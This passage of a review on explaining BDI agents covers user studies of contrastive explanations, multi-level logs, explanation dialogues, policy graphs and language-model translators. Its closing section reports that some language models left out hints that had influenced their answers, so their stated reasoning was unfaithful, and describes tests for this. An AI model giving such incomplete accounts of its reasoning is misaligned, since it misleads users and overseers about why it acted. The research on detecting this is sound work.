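Winikoff then tested the explanations on people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. He received 161 responses and kept 104, after excluding 30 people who had agreed with at least one absurd statement, such as that autonomous systems should be made of cheese, and 27 whose answers about trust were inconsistent.

One group of participants saw full explanations, another saw contrastive explanations and a third saw none. All of them read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a drone helping with search and rescue. After each scenario, they said whether they trusted the system and whether it had done what it should. The two groups that saw explanations also rated them. After the third scenario for each system, everyone filled in a longer questionnaire about trust.

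At the end, all participants compared side by side the full and contrastive answers for every scenario. Software had selected the factors, and Winikoff had put them into English by hand.

| What the system did | Factors in the full answer | Contrastive answer, in short | Which answer people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot took the ingredients from the cupboard | 5 | All the ingredients were at home | Contrastive |
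| The robot mixed the ingredients by hand | 3 | It had no mixer | Contrastive |
| The robot flipped the pancake with a spatula | 4 | It had a spatula | Full |
| The drone, low on battery, moved towards a charging station | 4 | It was not at the charging station | Full |
| The drone gave supplies to a first responder | 7 | It was with the responder, holding supplies it had not yet delivered | No clear preference |
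| The drone moved towards the depot | 7 | It was not at the depot and had no supplies | No clear preference |

The spatula answer was true, but it addressed a question that few participants are likely to have had. The foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it, and having a spatula explains why the robot didn't do that. The filter removed the fact that the first side was ready, because the robot would have needed that for throwing too. Someone watching is more likely to wonder why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment instead of letting it cook for longer, and the explanation they need is that the first side was ready. Winikoff suggests that this mismatch explains why people preferred the full answer.

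The charging scenario seems to have the same problem. The drone took "charging the battery" as the foil, so it explained that it was not yet at the charging station. Most people would probably want to know why it flew there instead of guiding the responder as agreed. It did so because its battery was low, but the filter had removed that reason. Unlike the spatula answer, this contrastive answer named its foil, but people preferred the full version in both cases, so naming the foil doesn't help much if the listener has a different one in mind.

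Participants' preferences in this experiment therefore depend on which foils Winikoff chose as well as on the contrastive form. A fairer test would let participants choose the foil before seeing the answer.

The advantage of contrastive answers was more consistent for trust. On a scale from 1 to 5, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive answers and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. Both differences were statistically significant.

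People who saw contrastive answers were also more confident that the robot had acted correctly in the first two pancake scenarios. The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of the explanations' quality or amount of detail. The contrastive group reported better understanding only in the scenario about mixing by hand. This is weak evidence, because with six scenarios there is about a one in four chance of getting at least one such result by luck.

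There are two reasons to be careful about the difference in trust. First, in the last two scenarios the drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the full answers said it had a task to guide the first responder. The contrastive answers left this out, and may have seemed more trustworthy partly because they didn't contain the apparent mistake. Second, Winikoff excluded the 27 people with inconsistent answers on the basis of their trust ratings, which were also what he was measuring, and this could have affected the comparison.

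### Compared with no explanation

Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than giving none. The medians for this comparison are hard to interpret because Winikoff appears to have swapped the two systems when reporting them. Earlier in the paper, the medians for full explanations are 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.17 for the drone, but in this comparison they are reversed. The medians for no explanation, 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, may also be swapped.

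In either order, trust was slightly higher without an explanation than with a full one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Winikoff reports this in his results, yet his discussion states that full explanations reduced trust, which the data don't establish.

There is better evidence that full explanations lowered people's confidence that the system had acted correctly. In the spatula and charging scenarios, participants who saw a full explanation were significantly less confident of this than those who saw none. Confidence did not differ significantly between contrastive answers and no explanation in any scenario. Oddly, spatula and charging were also the two scenarios in which people preferred the full answer when they could compare it with the contrastive one.

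Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations cause this loss of confidence. He also mentions that Kaptein and colleagues found people were less likely to follow a health-support system's recommendations when the system explained them. Kaptein and colleagues thought the explanations might have told people what they already knew. That could apply here too, since each scenario had already described the situation to the participants.

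### Trust, understanding and false explanations

Greater trust is only desirable if the system deserves it. Every action in the experiment was sensible, so participants were wrong to have less confidence in the system. But contrastive answers might raise trust just as much in a robot that flips its pancakes too early. The system never acted badly in the experiment, so the results can't show whether the answers help people decide when to trust it.

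Winikoff also measured understanding only by self-report. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I understand how the autonomous system made this decision", but nobody asked them to predict what the robot would do if it had a mixer, or if the pancake were not ready. In a study of self-driving cars that Winikoff cites, Omeiza and colleagues found no significant difference in understanding between people given contrastive explanations and those given plain answers to "why?", but the contrastive group was significantly better at working out who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

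The experiment also did not test whether people can detect a false explanation. Every answer came from the goal-plan tree, and many of the reasons repeated facts that the participants had just read. They knew the robot had no mixer, so they could have spotted a false claim about that. But a robot at home might mix by hand because that plan comes first in its file, and give the reason "I do not have a mixer". Its owner would have to look in the cupboard to find out that this is false.

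## Fitting the explanation to developers, designers and users

The pancake robot's owner and its developer may both ask why it mixed by hand, but they need different answers. The owner wants to know whether there is a mixer in the cupboard. The developer, who put the hand-mixing plan first in the file, needs to know which conditions the program checked and in what order. An explainer can prepare a separate account for each kind of reader, or it can choose what to reveal based on the questions each person asks.

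### One log, three levels

Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, take the first approach. Their logger extends the Jason interpreter and records each agent's run without extra work by the programmer. A second program turns the log into a "narrative", a list of events in sentence form, at one of three levels:

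- The implementation level is for developers. It shows the events of Jason's reasoning cycle, including the plans that were options and their conditions.
- The design level is for software designers. It keeps beliefs, goals, intentions and actions, and drops details specific to Jason.
- The domain level is for end users. Its events come from the system's requirements, such as "The robot delivered the beer to the owner".

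Each level has its own event types and a rule for which events explain which. The two upper levels also have rules for building their events from patterns of events in the level below. For example, "plan selected" and "intention created" in the log together become "new intention" at the design level.

The paper's example is a household robot that fetches beer for its owner, up to a daily limit of ten. Suppose the owner asks why the robot sent a message refusing another beer. Yan and colleagues sketched the domain row below by hand, because their prototype stops at the design level.

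| Level | Events leading to the refusal | Reason that the level's rule gives |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | The robot gets the goal that the owner has a beer, selects a plan whose condition is that the owner has had too much, and sends the message | The goal that the owner has a beer |
| Design | The robot adopts the goal, finds no applicable plan, forms an intention to handle the failure, and sends the message | The intention to handle the failure, using plan `p__3` |
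| Domain | The robot receives the request, finds that the daily limit rules it out, and refuses | The daily limit |

The first reason is odd because the implementation rule links an event to the nearest earlier goal in the same intention, and the only goal in this log is to give the owner a beer. The useful fact, that the owner has had too much, is in the condition of the selected plan. A developer can read it there, but neither the implementation rule nor the design rule picks it up. In the paper's hand-written version the plan is called `too_much_beer`, so a reader can guess the reason from the name, but in the prototype's output it is `p__3`. Winikoff's rules would report the condition itself.

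The last line of the log records that Jason removed the goal "because the goal is achieved", although the owner got no beer. A Jason programmer may realise that only the plan for handling the failure has finished. But the published mapping turns this kind of entry into the design-level event "goal achieved", so a designer could read first that the robot couldn't accomplish the goal and then that it had accomplished it.

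Yan and colleagues set a condition that should keep invented reasons out of the upper levels. If one event explains another at the design level, the log entries behind the first must explain the log entries behind the second. Their two rules don't meet this condition, since the design rule explains actions by intentions and the implementation rule explains them only by goals. They present the implementation rule as a simple example that others could improve. Even if the rules met the condition, an upper level could still leave out the reason that mattered, because the condition only prevents additions.

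An explanation can leave out details that one reader doesn't need but another does. The robot's code counts the beers the owner has had that day and refuses to serve another if the count is greater than ten. When the count is exactly ten, the robot still serves one, so the owner can have eleven. "You have reached the daily limit" is a good enough answer for the owner, but a developer who saw only that answer would not find the error.

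### Why the prototype stops before the end user

Software can build the two lower levels for any Jason agent because Jason defines plans and intentions, but it doesn't define the events of a particular domain. Someone has to take those events from the requirements, decide which events explain which others, and specify the pattern of design events that counts as each one. In the paper's sketch, a dropped goal followed by the plan `too_much_beer` counts as "Beer request refused due to daily limits". Yan and colleagues acknowledge that other designers might define the mapping differently, and they hadn't tested the tool with users when they published the framework in 2025. Their later summary, *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026), still leaves the domain level to future work.

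Hand-written links also make it easy to give a design-time reason. In the paper's table, "beer not available" is part of the explanation for "new stock ordered". In one of the paper's debugging examples, a programmer has forgotten the line that updates the robot's beliefs after a delivery, so the robot orders five more beers when five have just arrived. With the domain link, the owner would get the explanation that there was no beer, when in fact there was beer and the robot believed there was none. An explanation for users should therefore keep the words "I thought", no matter how much technical detail it leaves out.

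Writing explanations in the first person makes them livelier, but it may also suggest deliberation that never happened. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2023) described an earlier version of the framework in *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems*. They worded its middle level as "I committed to desire…" and "I gave up desire…", hoping that readers would put themselves in the agent's position.

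### The coffee run at three levels

The coffee run shows what can go wrong between levels. The explanations below are illustrations, not the output of any tool. They answer "Why did you fetch your card?" for the office-first agent, and assume a trace that records the agent's comparisons.

| Level | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Implementation | Turn 1, `getCoffee`: office unavailable (`annInOffice` false); kitchen and shop available; kitchen better on price; adopt kitchen. Turn 2, `getStaffCard`: own and colleague's cards available; own card preferred; adopt own card. Action: fetch own card. |
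| Design | The agent wanted kitchen coffee. It believed that a staff card was available and that Ann was not in her office, and it preferred the kitchen to the shop. It had its own card and preferred it to a colleague's. |
| Domain, first draft | "Ann is out, so I'm getting coffee from the kitchen, and I need my card for that." |

Unlike the implementation-level explanation, the design-level one omits the turn numbers and the fact that the agent chose between the kitchen and the shop by price. It adds nothing false, because the agent explicitly believed that Ann was out.

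The domain draft leaves out the shop, the colleague's card and both preferences, which is acceptable for most users. But it adds two errors. "Ann is out" states a belief as a fact, and will be wrong if she has come back. "I need my card" is wrong because a colleague's card would have worked too. A better version is "I think Ann is out, so I'm getting coffee from the kitchen. The first step is to get a staff card, and I'm using my own." The "so" is accurate because Ann's absence did make the difference for this agent.

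The same sentence would mislead people about the kitchen-first agent, which would have gone to the kitchen anyway. A domain rule that looks for "kitchen plan adopted while Ann is out" matches both agents, so the rule also has to use the agent's preferences or the result of a re-run to tell them apart. Yan and colleagues want each level to be self-contained so that readers never have to look at another. That is sensible for readers, but the explainer should still check each user-level sentence against the trace.

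### Letting the listener steer

In *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, Dennis and Oren (2022) assume that a person who is puzzled by an agent has a different version of the run in mind. The person may be unaware of a plan, be wrong about the agent's priorities, or think that it perceived something it didn't. The purpose of the dialogue is to find the difference, so the explainer doesn't need to know what a "user" or a "developer" wants to hear, as it would with fixed levels of explanation.

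Each side begins with its own complete version of the run and knows nothing of the other's. One side asks why the agent did an action at a certain time, or why it didn't. An action is explained by the plan that produced it, a plan by the beliefs that made it available, and a belief by either something the agent perceived or an earlier plan that added it. Either side may accept a statement, question it or give a conflicting one. Each side records what the other has committed to so that it can detect conflicts.

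In their example, a rover should drive to a waypoint, then to a site where it will drill for a sample. It stops at the waypoint, and the human asks why it didn't make the second move. The rover asks why the human expected it to. The human names the plan for the second move and, when asked, gives its three conditions: the rover was at the waypoint, it had the goal of reaching the site, and the terrain was safe. The rover agrees with the first two but replies that the terrain had stopped being safe at time 15. When the human asks why, it answers that it perceived this. The human now knows which assumption was wrong, without having to read about the rover's other beliefs.

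The coffee agent could handle a question about Ann in the same way. If someone asks why it didn't go to her office, it can ask what they expected, learn that they thought she was in, and reply that it believed she was out. The listener supplies the foil, so the program doesn't have to guess it, as it does in contrastive filtering.

Dennis and Oren prove several properties of these dialogues:

- If each side's record of the other's version is correct at the start, it stays correct, because nobody may assert something that isn't in their own version.
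- A side can always respond to an open question.
- Every dialogue ends if the plans and their conditions are finite. The questions keep going back to earlier times, and nothing comes before time 0.
- If the two versions disagree about an action, there is a dialogue that ends at the cause: a plan that one side doesn't have, a difference in priority, or a difference in what the agent perceived.

The last property guarantees only that some dialogue will find the cause. Without guidance on what to ask, the program produced many digressions, and Dennis and Oren chose the two examples they printed because those made intuitive sense. They therefore add a strategy in which each side asks "why?" only about things that conflict with its own version, and does so whenever possible. They prove that the sides can still always respond under this strategy.

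The proofs also assume a listener very unlike most users. Both sides must have a full version of the run and apply the agent's rules without mistakes or forgetting. In the implementation, the "human" was a second program. A visitor who sees the coffee agent pick up a card has no list of its plans to compare, and may want to say only "I thought you'd go to Ann's." The dialogue may also find only one of several disagreements, and it finds none if both sides share the same mistake, for example if the rover and the human both trust a faulty terrain sensor.

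In their other example, the dialogue finds the difference but does not explain it to the human. A robot inspects some barrels when the human expected it to inspect a wall. The dialogue ends when the human states that the wall plan has priority. The robot can now tell that they disagree, since its own plans for the wall and the barrels have equal priority, but the dialogue has no step for telling the human this. It also has no step for explaining that the robot chose the barrels because the program picks at random between equally preferred plans. A builder would need to add both steps, along with wording that people can understand, since the printed exchanges quote plans as code.

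### When people want an explanation, and which one

A dialogue starts only when somebody asks, but a household robot might also offer an explanation unprompted, and then it needs a way to tell when one is welcome. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, surveyed 33 students, researchers and academic staff about a robot that cleans a kitchen. Each person read at least three of six scenarios. In one, the user asks the robot to put used cups in the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher and opens it before touching the cups.

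Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. In 120 responses, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). The interval may be too narrow, because the analysis appears to treat several answers from the same person as independent, but the direction of the result is still believable.

The participants then rated the usefulness of six explanations for each action:

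| What the explanation contained | Average rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| The key contextual factors | 4.38 |
| The key contextual factors and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| An extensive list of current beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive list of current intentions | 3.34 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The specific action | 1.53 |

The goal probably did badly because, as in the coffee survey, participants already knew it. The long lists did fairly well, which suggests that people mind irrelevant detail less than they mind missing the relevant fact. Wang and colleagues report no statistical tests of the differences between the six.

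This survey can't show whether audiences differ, because 70% of its participants were aged 25 to 34 and all came from academic institutions. Kaptein and colleagues (2017) compared two audiences in *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*. A Nao, a small humanoid robot programmed as a BDI agent, explained its actions to 19 children and 19 adults, using either goals or beliefs. The adults were significantly more likely than the children to prefer the goals. Because the study was small and measured preference instead of understanding, it supports letting listeners choose between the two, but doesn't justify giving every child beliefs and every adult goals.

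### Deciding when to speak

Wang and colleagues turned their findings into two algorithms for Jason. For each action, the first keeps a list of the actions that a particular user would expect next. If the robot's next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list. If the lists start empty, the robot explains everything once and then explains less and less. The second algorithm builds the explanation by collecting the context conditions of the plans that led to the action, then finding the next step that will change one of them. For the dishwasher, this should give something like "The dishwasher is closed, so I'm going to open it."

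Both would need changes before they could explain the coffee run:

- The first algorithm compares neighbouring actions within one plan, so it never checks a plan's first action. Fetching the card is the first and only action of the own-card plan, and the robot would do it without a word.
- The formula in the second algorithm collects conditions only from the plans above the current one, although the text says that it includes the current plan too. For a plan with nothing above it, the formula returns no conditions at all.
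- The second algorithm reports the conditions of chosen plans and ignores rejected ones, so the office-first agent would never mention Ann.

The growing list can also mislead users when the agent repeats an action for a different reason. Suppose the coffee agent explains one day that it is fetching its card to get coffee, and a week later it fetches the card to show a guard. The sequence of actions is now familiar, so the agent stays silent and the user assumes that it wants coffee. The list should store the reason along with the action, and the agent should speak again when the reason changes. Wang and colleagues implemented the algorithms in a simulated household but didn't report testing them with users.

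### What to say first and what to keep

For a user, a good first answer is one or two sentences that give the deciding belief and, if the agent compared its options, the comparison. It should mention the goal only if the user might not know it. The other factors can wait until the user asks, unless leaving them out would mislead. A user who disagrees with the answer should be able to say what they expected, as in Dennis and Oren's dialogue, so that the agent can address the difference directly.

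By default, a developer's tool should instead show every option and let the developer filter the list, because the fault may be in a condition that the interpreter never reached or in the order of two plans. The tool by Yan and colleagues does this at its implementation level, but it can't yet answer questions about why an agent did *not* do something. It also helps little when the cause is outside the agent. In one of their examples, the programmer deletes the step that opens the fridge. The log records that taking the beer failed, but not that the door was shut.

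An accident investigator has to find out what happened in the world as well as what the agent believed. The record should therefore include:

- raw sensor readings and messages, with the source of each belief, so that the investigator can tell a wrong belief from a wrong decision;
- clock times, since an order of events is enough for Winikoff's rules but not for matching the log with a camera or with another machine's log;
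- the exact version of the program and its plan library;
- the explanations that the agent gave at the time, in case somebody relied on a false one.

The record also has to survive an accident. The prototype by Yan and colleagues holds each agent's history in memory before writing it to a file, which is fine for short experiments. But a robot that loses power in a collision could lose the entries that matter most, so a deployed system should write entries to storage as it runs.

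IEEE 7001-2021, an engineering standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, also treats these groups separately. It distinguishes users and the general public from safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each group but doesn't specify which level a given system should reach. For investigators, the levels mainly concern what the system records. For users, the higher levels include being able to ask "Why did you just do that?" and "What would you do if…?"

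A BDI agent can use its trace to explain why it acted as it did. To find out what it would have done with different beliefs, the explainer must re-run the agent with those beliefs. If the agent controls a robot, the explainer must be able to do this without moving the robot.

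## When the reasons are inferred or worded by another model

An explainer can read a BDI agent's reasons from its trace because the program has stored them. A neural network that controls a robot may store no goals, so an explainer has to infer its reasons from what it does. Even when the reasons are on record, a language model that words the explanation may add a reason that isn't in the trace.

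### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, explain agents without looking at their programs. Their method has four steps:

1. Watch the agent many times, and describe each situation by a few facts, such as "holding a card".
2. Count how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and which situation follows. These counts make up the policy graph.
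3. Suggest a desire. A person does this by naming an action and the situations in which the agent would want to do it, such as getting coffee when it is in the kitchen with a card.
4. For every situation, calculate the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire. This probability is the agent's "intention" in that situation.

In symbols, the intention to fulfil a desire from situation *s* is:

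*I*(*s*) = Σ *P*(path) × *P*(desired action | last situation on the path)

The sum covers every path from *s* to a situation where the agent could fulfil the desire. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

Suppose someone who can't read the coffee agent's program watches it for 100 mornings. It goes straight to Ann's office on 50 of them and fetches its card on the other 50. With the card, it sets off for the kitchen 40 times and shows the card to a guard 10 times. The kitchen is locked on four of the 40 trips, and the agent gets coffee on the other 36. Its intention to get kitchen coffee is therefore 36/100 = 0.36 at the start of the morning, 36/50 = 0.72 once it has the card, and 1 in the kitchen.

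A probability of 0.36 is a weak basis for saying that an agent intends something, so the method has a commitment threshold, the lowest probability at which the listener will attribute the intention. Two measures show the threshold's effect. Interpretability is the share of observed moments at which the method attributes the intention. Reliability is the average probability, over those moments, that the agent will fulfil it. The coffee example has 250 observed moments, one for each place or stage the agent reaches.

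| Threshold | Where the method attributes the intention | Interpretability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | At the start, with the card, in the kitchen | 74% | 58% |
| 0.5 | With the card, in the kitchen | 34% | 84% |
| 0.8 | In the kitchen | 14% | 100% |

The method explains an action by finding an intention that has reached the threshold and that the action increases or might increase. With a threshold of 0.3, the explanation is that the agent fetched its card to get kitchen coffee, because fetching the card raises the probability of getting it from 0.36 to 0.72. With a threshold of 0.5, the method gives no explanation.

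### What the method found in a cooking game

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it. They built the graphs from 1,500 games of up to 400 steps. The desires they suggested were to put an onion in an empty pot, to add one to a pot that already had some, and to deliver soup.

The graphs showed patterns that would be hard to see in the agents' networks. In a cramped kitchen, one agent of each trained pair did most of the cooking and the other most of the delivering. In another kitchen, where the agents had to pass things over a counter, one agent spent 80% of its time waiting for onions. It had no attributed intention for much of the game because it could not fulfil any of the desires while it waited.

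In one situation, an agent holds a dish in front of a pot of finished soup. Its intention to deliver soup is 0.505, just above the threshold of 0.5, so the method's explanation is that it picks up the soup to deliver it. With a threshold of 0.51, the same action would have no explanation. Picking up the soup raises the intention by only 0.08. When asked how the agent will deliver the soup, the method gives the most favourable route, on which the intention rises to 0.82, then 0.89, then 1. Someone who saw only this route would be too confident that the agent will succeed. The method can also sample routes at random, including ones that fail, which gives a fairer picture.

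The researchers say the figure of 0.505 is low because the agent gives up on delivering 49.5% of the time, to let its partner do it. The partner often picks up a dish of its own and stops cooking if it can't get any soup. This may be true, but "to let its partner do it" is another inferred motive, since the graph contains only frequencies.

Some of the 49.5% could also be deliveries that the agent makes later, rather than ones it abandons. An agent that repeatedly delivers soup will eventually deliver more from almost any situation, so the full sum would be close to 1 nearly everywhere. But the program ignores contributions below a set minimum, which removes many long or unlikely routes.

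### Useful predictions and faithful explanations

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe reliability as whether an explanation is factually correct, but they measure how often an attributed intention is fulfilled. An agent can bring about the predicted outcome without having it as a goal. They acknowledge that some agents may have no explicit intentions, and defend the attributions as useful. That defence is a reasonable use of Dennett's intentional stance, but usefulness doesn't make the attributions faithful.

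On ten of the 50 mornings when the coffee agent fetched its card, it did so for the guard. At a threshold of 0.3, the method still attributes those ten fetches to the desire for coffee, while a trace would show the guard's request as the reason. In the graph, what happens next depends only on the present situation, so the method can't use an earlier request from the guard unless the observer has included "a guard has asked for the card" among the facts. It also can't attribute a desire to the agent that nobody has suggested.

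Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, points out that the figure also has the weakness of mixing what the agent wants with what it can do. She proposes a second figure, the "potential intention", which is the highest probability of fulfilling the desire that the agent could reach if it chose every action for that purpose. With the card in hand, the coffee agent could reach 0.9 by always going to the kitchen, since the door is locked one time in ten. Its actual figure is 0.72. The visits to the guard account for the gap of 0.18, and the locked door accounts for the remaining 0.1 between 0.9 and 1. The second figure is an improvement, but it still describes behaviour and doesn't show which goals the program contains.

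The method also can't predict what the agent would do in a situation that nobody has observed. If Ann has never come back during the walk to the kitchen, the graph has no counts for that case. To test it by re-running the agent with one belief changed, a tester needs access to the program.

An explanation based on a policy graph should therefore be worded as a prediction, such as "When it has its card, it usually goes on to get coffee from the kitchen", rather than as "I wanted kitchen coffee". Researchers could build a policy graph of a BDI agent without looking at its goals, then compare the attributed intentions with the agent's trace to find out how often they agree.

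### A language model between the agent and the user

BDI agents exchange structured messages, which most users can't read or write. *ChatBDI* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) adds an interpreter agent that uses a language model to turn the user's sentence into a message that a Jason agent can process, and to turn the agent's reply into English. The programmer doesn't have to change the agents' source code, because the interpreter sends the running agents the extra plans they need.

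This adds an opportunity for error before the agent has said anything. If the language model misunderstands the question, the agent may give a true answer to a different one. Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, in *Let Me Talk to You!*, tested this direction of translation with several language models, on sentences from ten subject areas such as banking, cooking and booking:

| Task | Average accuracy |
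|---|---|
| Find the stored item closest to the user's sentence | 82.9% |
| Identify the type of message, such as telling or asking | 63.6% |
| Write the exact content of the message | 25.2% |
| Get both the type and the content right | 17.5% |

The system could do better than the averages suggest. The best model at identifying the type of message was right more than 90% of the time, and a different model, the best at writing the exact content, was right 45% of the time. Some errors were only in capital letters or quotation marks, which ordinary software could correct. Others changed the meaning, as when a model classified a request for information containing the word "tell" as a statement. A simple safeguard is to show the user the question as the agent received it, in fixed wording, before giving the answer.

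The answer's content can also be wrong for the user's question. When a user asks how an agent handles a goal, ChatBDI fetches the matching plans from the agent's library and the language model describes them. This helps a user who wants to know what the agent can do. But if the user wants to know why the agent acted as it did with this morning's coffee, the description may include a plan the agent didn't use, and the user will mistake a design-time reason for the actual one.

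The last step, in which the model turns the reply into English, can add, drop or distort a reason. Gatti and colleagues warn that a language model may distort what the agent intended, but their experiments cover only the translation of users' sentences, so the accuracy figures don't measure how often ChatBDI words an agent's answer correctly.

### Plans written by a language model

A language model can also write the plans themselves. In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues let a running agent request new plans for a goal. The request includes the agent's beliefs, goals, existing plans and available actions. The new plans may use only the agent's existing actions, but they may contain goals and beliefs it has never had.

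In their example, an agent on a grid has the goal of reaching home but no plan for it. With a good set of generated plans, the agent would stop if it is already home, step towards home if it can see it, and otherwise move in a random free direction and try again. The last plan includes a new goal, choosing a free direction. The agent has no plan for this either, so it has to query the language model again.

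Winikoff and colleagues warn that generated plans may be harder to trace because they lack a stable structure. This is a problem if the model writes a different plan each time. But once a generated plan is in the library, the interpreter checks its condition like any other plan's, and the trace can record the result. An explanation such as "I couldn't see home, so I moved in a random direction" can then be as faithful for a generated plan as for a handwritten one.

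Invented beliefs are a bigger problem. Suppose a language model writes a plan for getting coffee at the shop, with the condition `not queueAtShop`. If the agent has no sensor for queues and nobody tells it about them, it never acquires the belief `queueAtShop`. Because it treats missing beliefs as false, the condition always passes. The agent will then explain that it went to the shop because there was no queue, even if there was a long one. Checking the trace won't reveal the fault, because the interpreter did test the condition. The program that adds new plans should reject any condition containing a belief that nothing can change.

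The record should also include the generated plan, the request that produced it and the version of the language model. A tester who re-runs the agent must use the stored plan, because a newly generated one might differ and change the action for reasons unrelated to the belief under test.

### Checking the wording against the computed factors

Winikoff and colleagues plan to connect ChatBDI to AgentSpeaX, which would supply the factors for the language model to put into words. This would give the model the right material, but it wouldn't stop the model from adding to it. A program can check the text before the user sees it:

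1. Compute the factors for the action and time in question.
2. Split the generated text into separate claims.
3. Match each claim to a factor. They must agree on the content and the time, on whether a condition was true or false, and on which option the agent preferred.
4. Delete any reason that has no match.
5. Check whether the remaining text misleads by leaving something out.

Suppose a language model receives the six factors from the coffee run and writes, "Ann was out and I was in a hurry, so I fetched my card to get coffee from the kitchen."

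| Claim | Matching factor | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ann was out | `B:¬AnnInOffice` | Keep, as "I thought Ann was out" |
| I was in a hurry | None | Delete |
| I wanted coffee from the kitchen | `D:getKitchenCoffee` | Keep |

It is plausible that the agent was in a hurry, because the kitchen is nearer than the shop. The closest factor is the agent's preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee, but an agent can prefer the nearer option without being short of time. A listener who believed the agent was in a hurry might expect it to go to the shop on a quiet day. The corrected answer is "I thought Ann was out, and I preferred the kitchen to the shop, so I fetched my card to get coffee there."

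The word "so" means that these reasons led to the action, which needs a separate check. A re-run would support the claim about Ann for the office-first agent but not for the kitchen-first one.

Matching claims to factors automatically is the hard part. One could translate the sentence back into the agent's language and compare the results, but ChatBDI's models wrote the exact content only 25.2% of the time when translating in that direction. A second language model could do the matching, but it might accept "I was in a hurry" as a paraphrase of the preference.

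For a small agent, it is safer to have a person write one sentence for each possible factor and have the program join the relevant ones. The coffee run needs only six such sentences. The language model can still help interpret the user's question, since the user can see and correct a mistake there. If an agent has too many factors for this, the explainer should show the matching factor beside each claim and use a fixed sentence instead whenever a claim has no match.

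### Agents that state their own reasons

Some agents have no BDI interpreter, and a language model chooses their actions. Such an agent can write "I believed that Ann was out, and I wanted coffee", which looks just like a BDI explanation. Developers sometimes encourage this format. Ciatto and colleagues describe BDIPrompting, a method that presents a planning problem to a language model in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions.

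Statements in this format aren't necessarily records of what the program consulted. A Jason agent's interpreter must check whether Ann is in before the agent can adopt the plan for Ann's office, but a language model has no corresponding step. It calculates each new piece of text from everything before it, including things it may never mention. If a language-model agent states a reason after it has acted, the statement can't have influenced the action. If it writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning becomes part of the input and can affect the action, but so can the rest of the input.

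Researchers often test stated reasoning by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model first answers without a hint. The researchers then ask again, adding an opening line that says a Stanford professor thinks the answer is one of the options the model didn't choose. They examine cases where the model switches to the professor's answer, since the hint probably caused the switch. Many earlier studies counted the reasoning as unfaithful if it didn't mention the hint.

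Models often fail by that standard. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 frequently left out what had influenced their answers. For some types of hint, their reasoning was faithful as little as 25% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, so current models may do better or worse.

The same paper reports that models acknowledged hints much more often in their reasoning than in the answers they showed users. A search for keywords related to the hints found acknowledgments in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Anyone investigating such an agent should therefore keep both the reasoning and the answer. The search detects only mentions of the hint, and a model can mention a hint without using it.

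The best defence of stated reasoning is that an incomplete explanation can still be faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to look more closely at one answer and find a good argument for it. If that argument determines the answer, the model has given a true reason and left out what prompted it. The paper also points out that a model may mention the hint only when checking its finished answer, so a mention doesn't prove that the hint influenced the answer.

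This defence is right that omitting the hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false, but the omission can still mislead. A user who wants to know whether the model defers to professors would get the wrong idea from an explanation that contains only the argument. The hint experiments are therefore good evidence that stated reasoning is incomplete, and weaker evidence that the stated steps had no effect.

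Researchers can test whether the steps had an effect by intervening in the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. *Thought Branches* (2025) has the model generate its reasoning again from different points to find where a hint changes the likely answer. A hint might cause one obvious error, or it might slightly bias many steps, in which case no single sentence would reveal its influence.

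A tester could do something similar with a language-model version of the coffee agent. If the agent writes "Ann is out, so I'll go to the kitchen", the tester can change the first part to "Ann is in", delete the rest and let the agent continue. The tester has to repeat this many times, because the model may continue the same text differently. If the agent now usually goes to Ann's office, the stated belief affects its choice. This doesn't rule out other influences, such as an earlier line in the input praising the kitchen.

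Montese plans to study how adding a language model to an agent affects the reliability of its explanations. The effect will probably depend on what the language model does. If it only reads Ann's messages and adds "Ann is out" to a BDI agent's beliefs, the interpreter still checks that belief before it adopts a plan. The trace can then show that the agent used the belief, but not why the language model concluded that Ann was out.
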